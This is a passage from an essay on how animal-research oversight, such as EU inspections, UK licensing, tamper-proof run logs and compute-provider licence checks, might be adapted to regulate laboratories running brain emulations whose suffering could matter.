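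The evidence for a lawsuit over an emulation's suffering would be on the laboratory's own computers, so a legal duty to keep tamper-proof logs of every run would help whoever enforces the rules. Each year, EU inspectors must visit at least a third of the laboratories that use animals and all of those that use primates, sometimes without warning. They mostly see what is happening to living mice on the day of the visit, but with logs they could check a whole year of emulation runs. This would answer part of Chomanski's case against committees, which is that they struggle to monitor what researchers do, though it would not help if the inspectors didn't care.

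Reviewers would also have to approve a range of settings in advance, along with the endpoints that stop a run automatically. An EU authority normally has 40 working days to decide on a project, and engineers who might change 40 parameters in one afternoon can't wait that long for each change.

Amateurs would be harder to regulate. According to Bostrom, Britain licenses each animal research project, each person who works on it and the establishment where it takes place, but somebody using a stolen file may have no establishment to license. Running a detailed model of a mouse-sized brain currently takes a very large computer, whose operators could ask to see a licence first. Chomanski suggests that unusual electricity use might expose secret laboratories. Both methods will become much less useful as hardware improves, so laboratories would have to guard their files from the start, especially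 the damaged ones.
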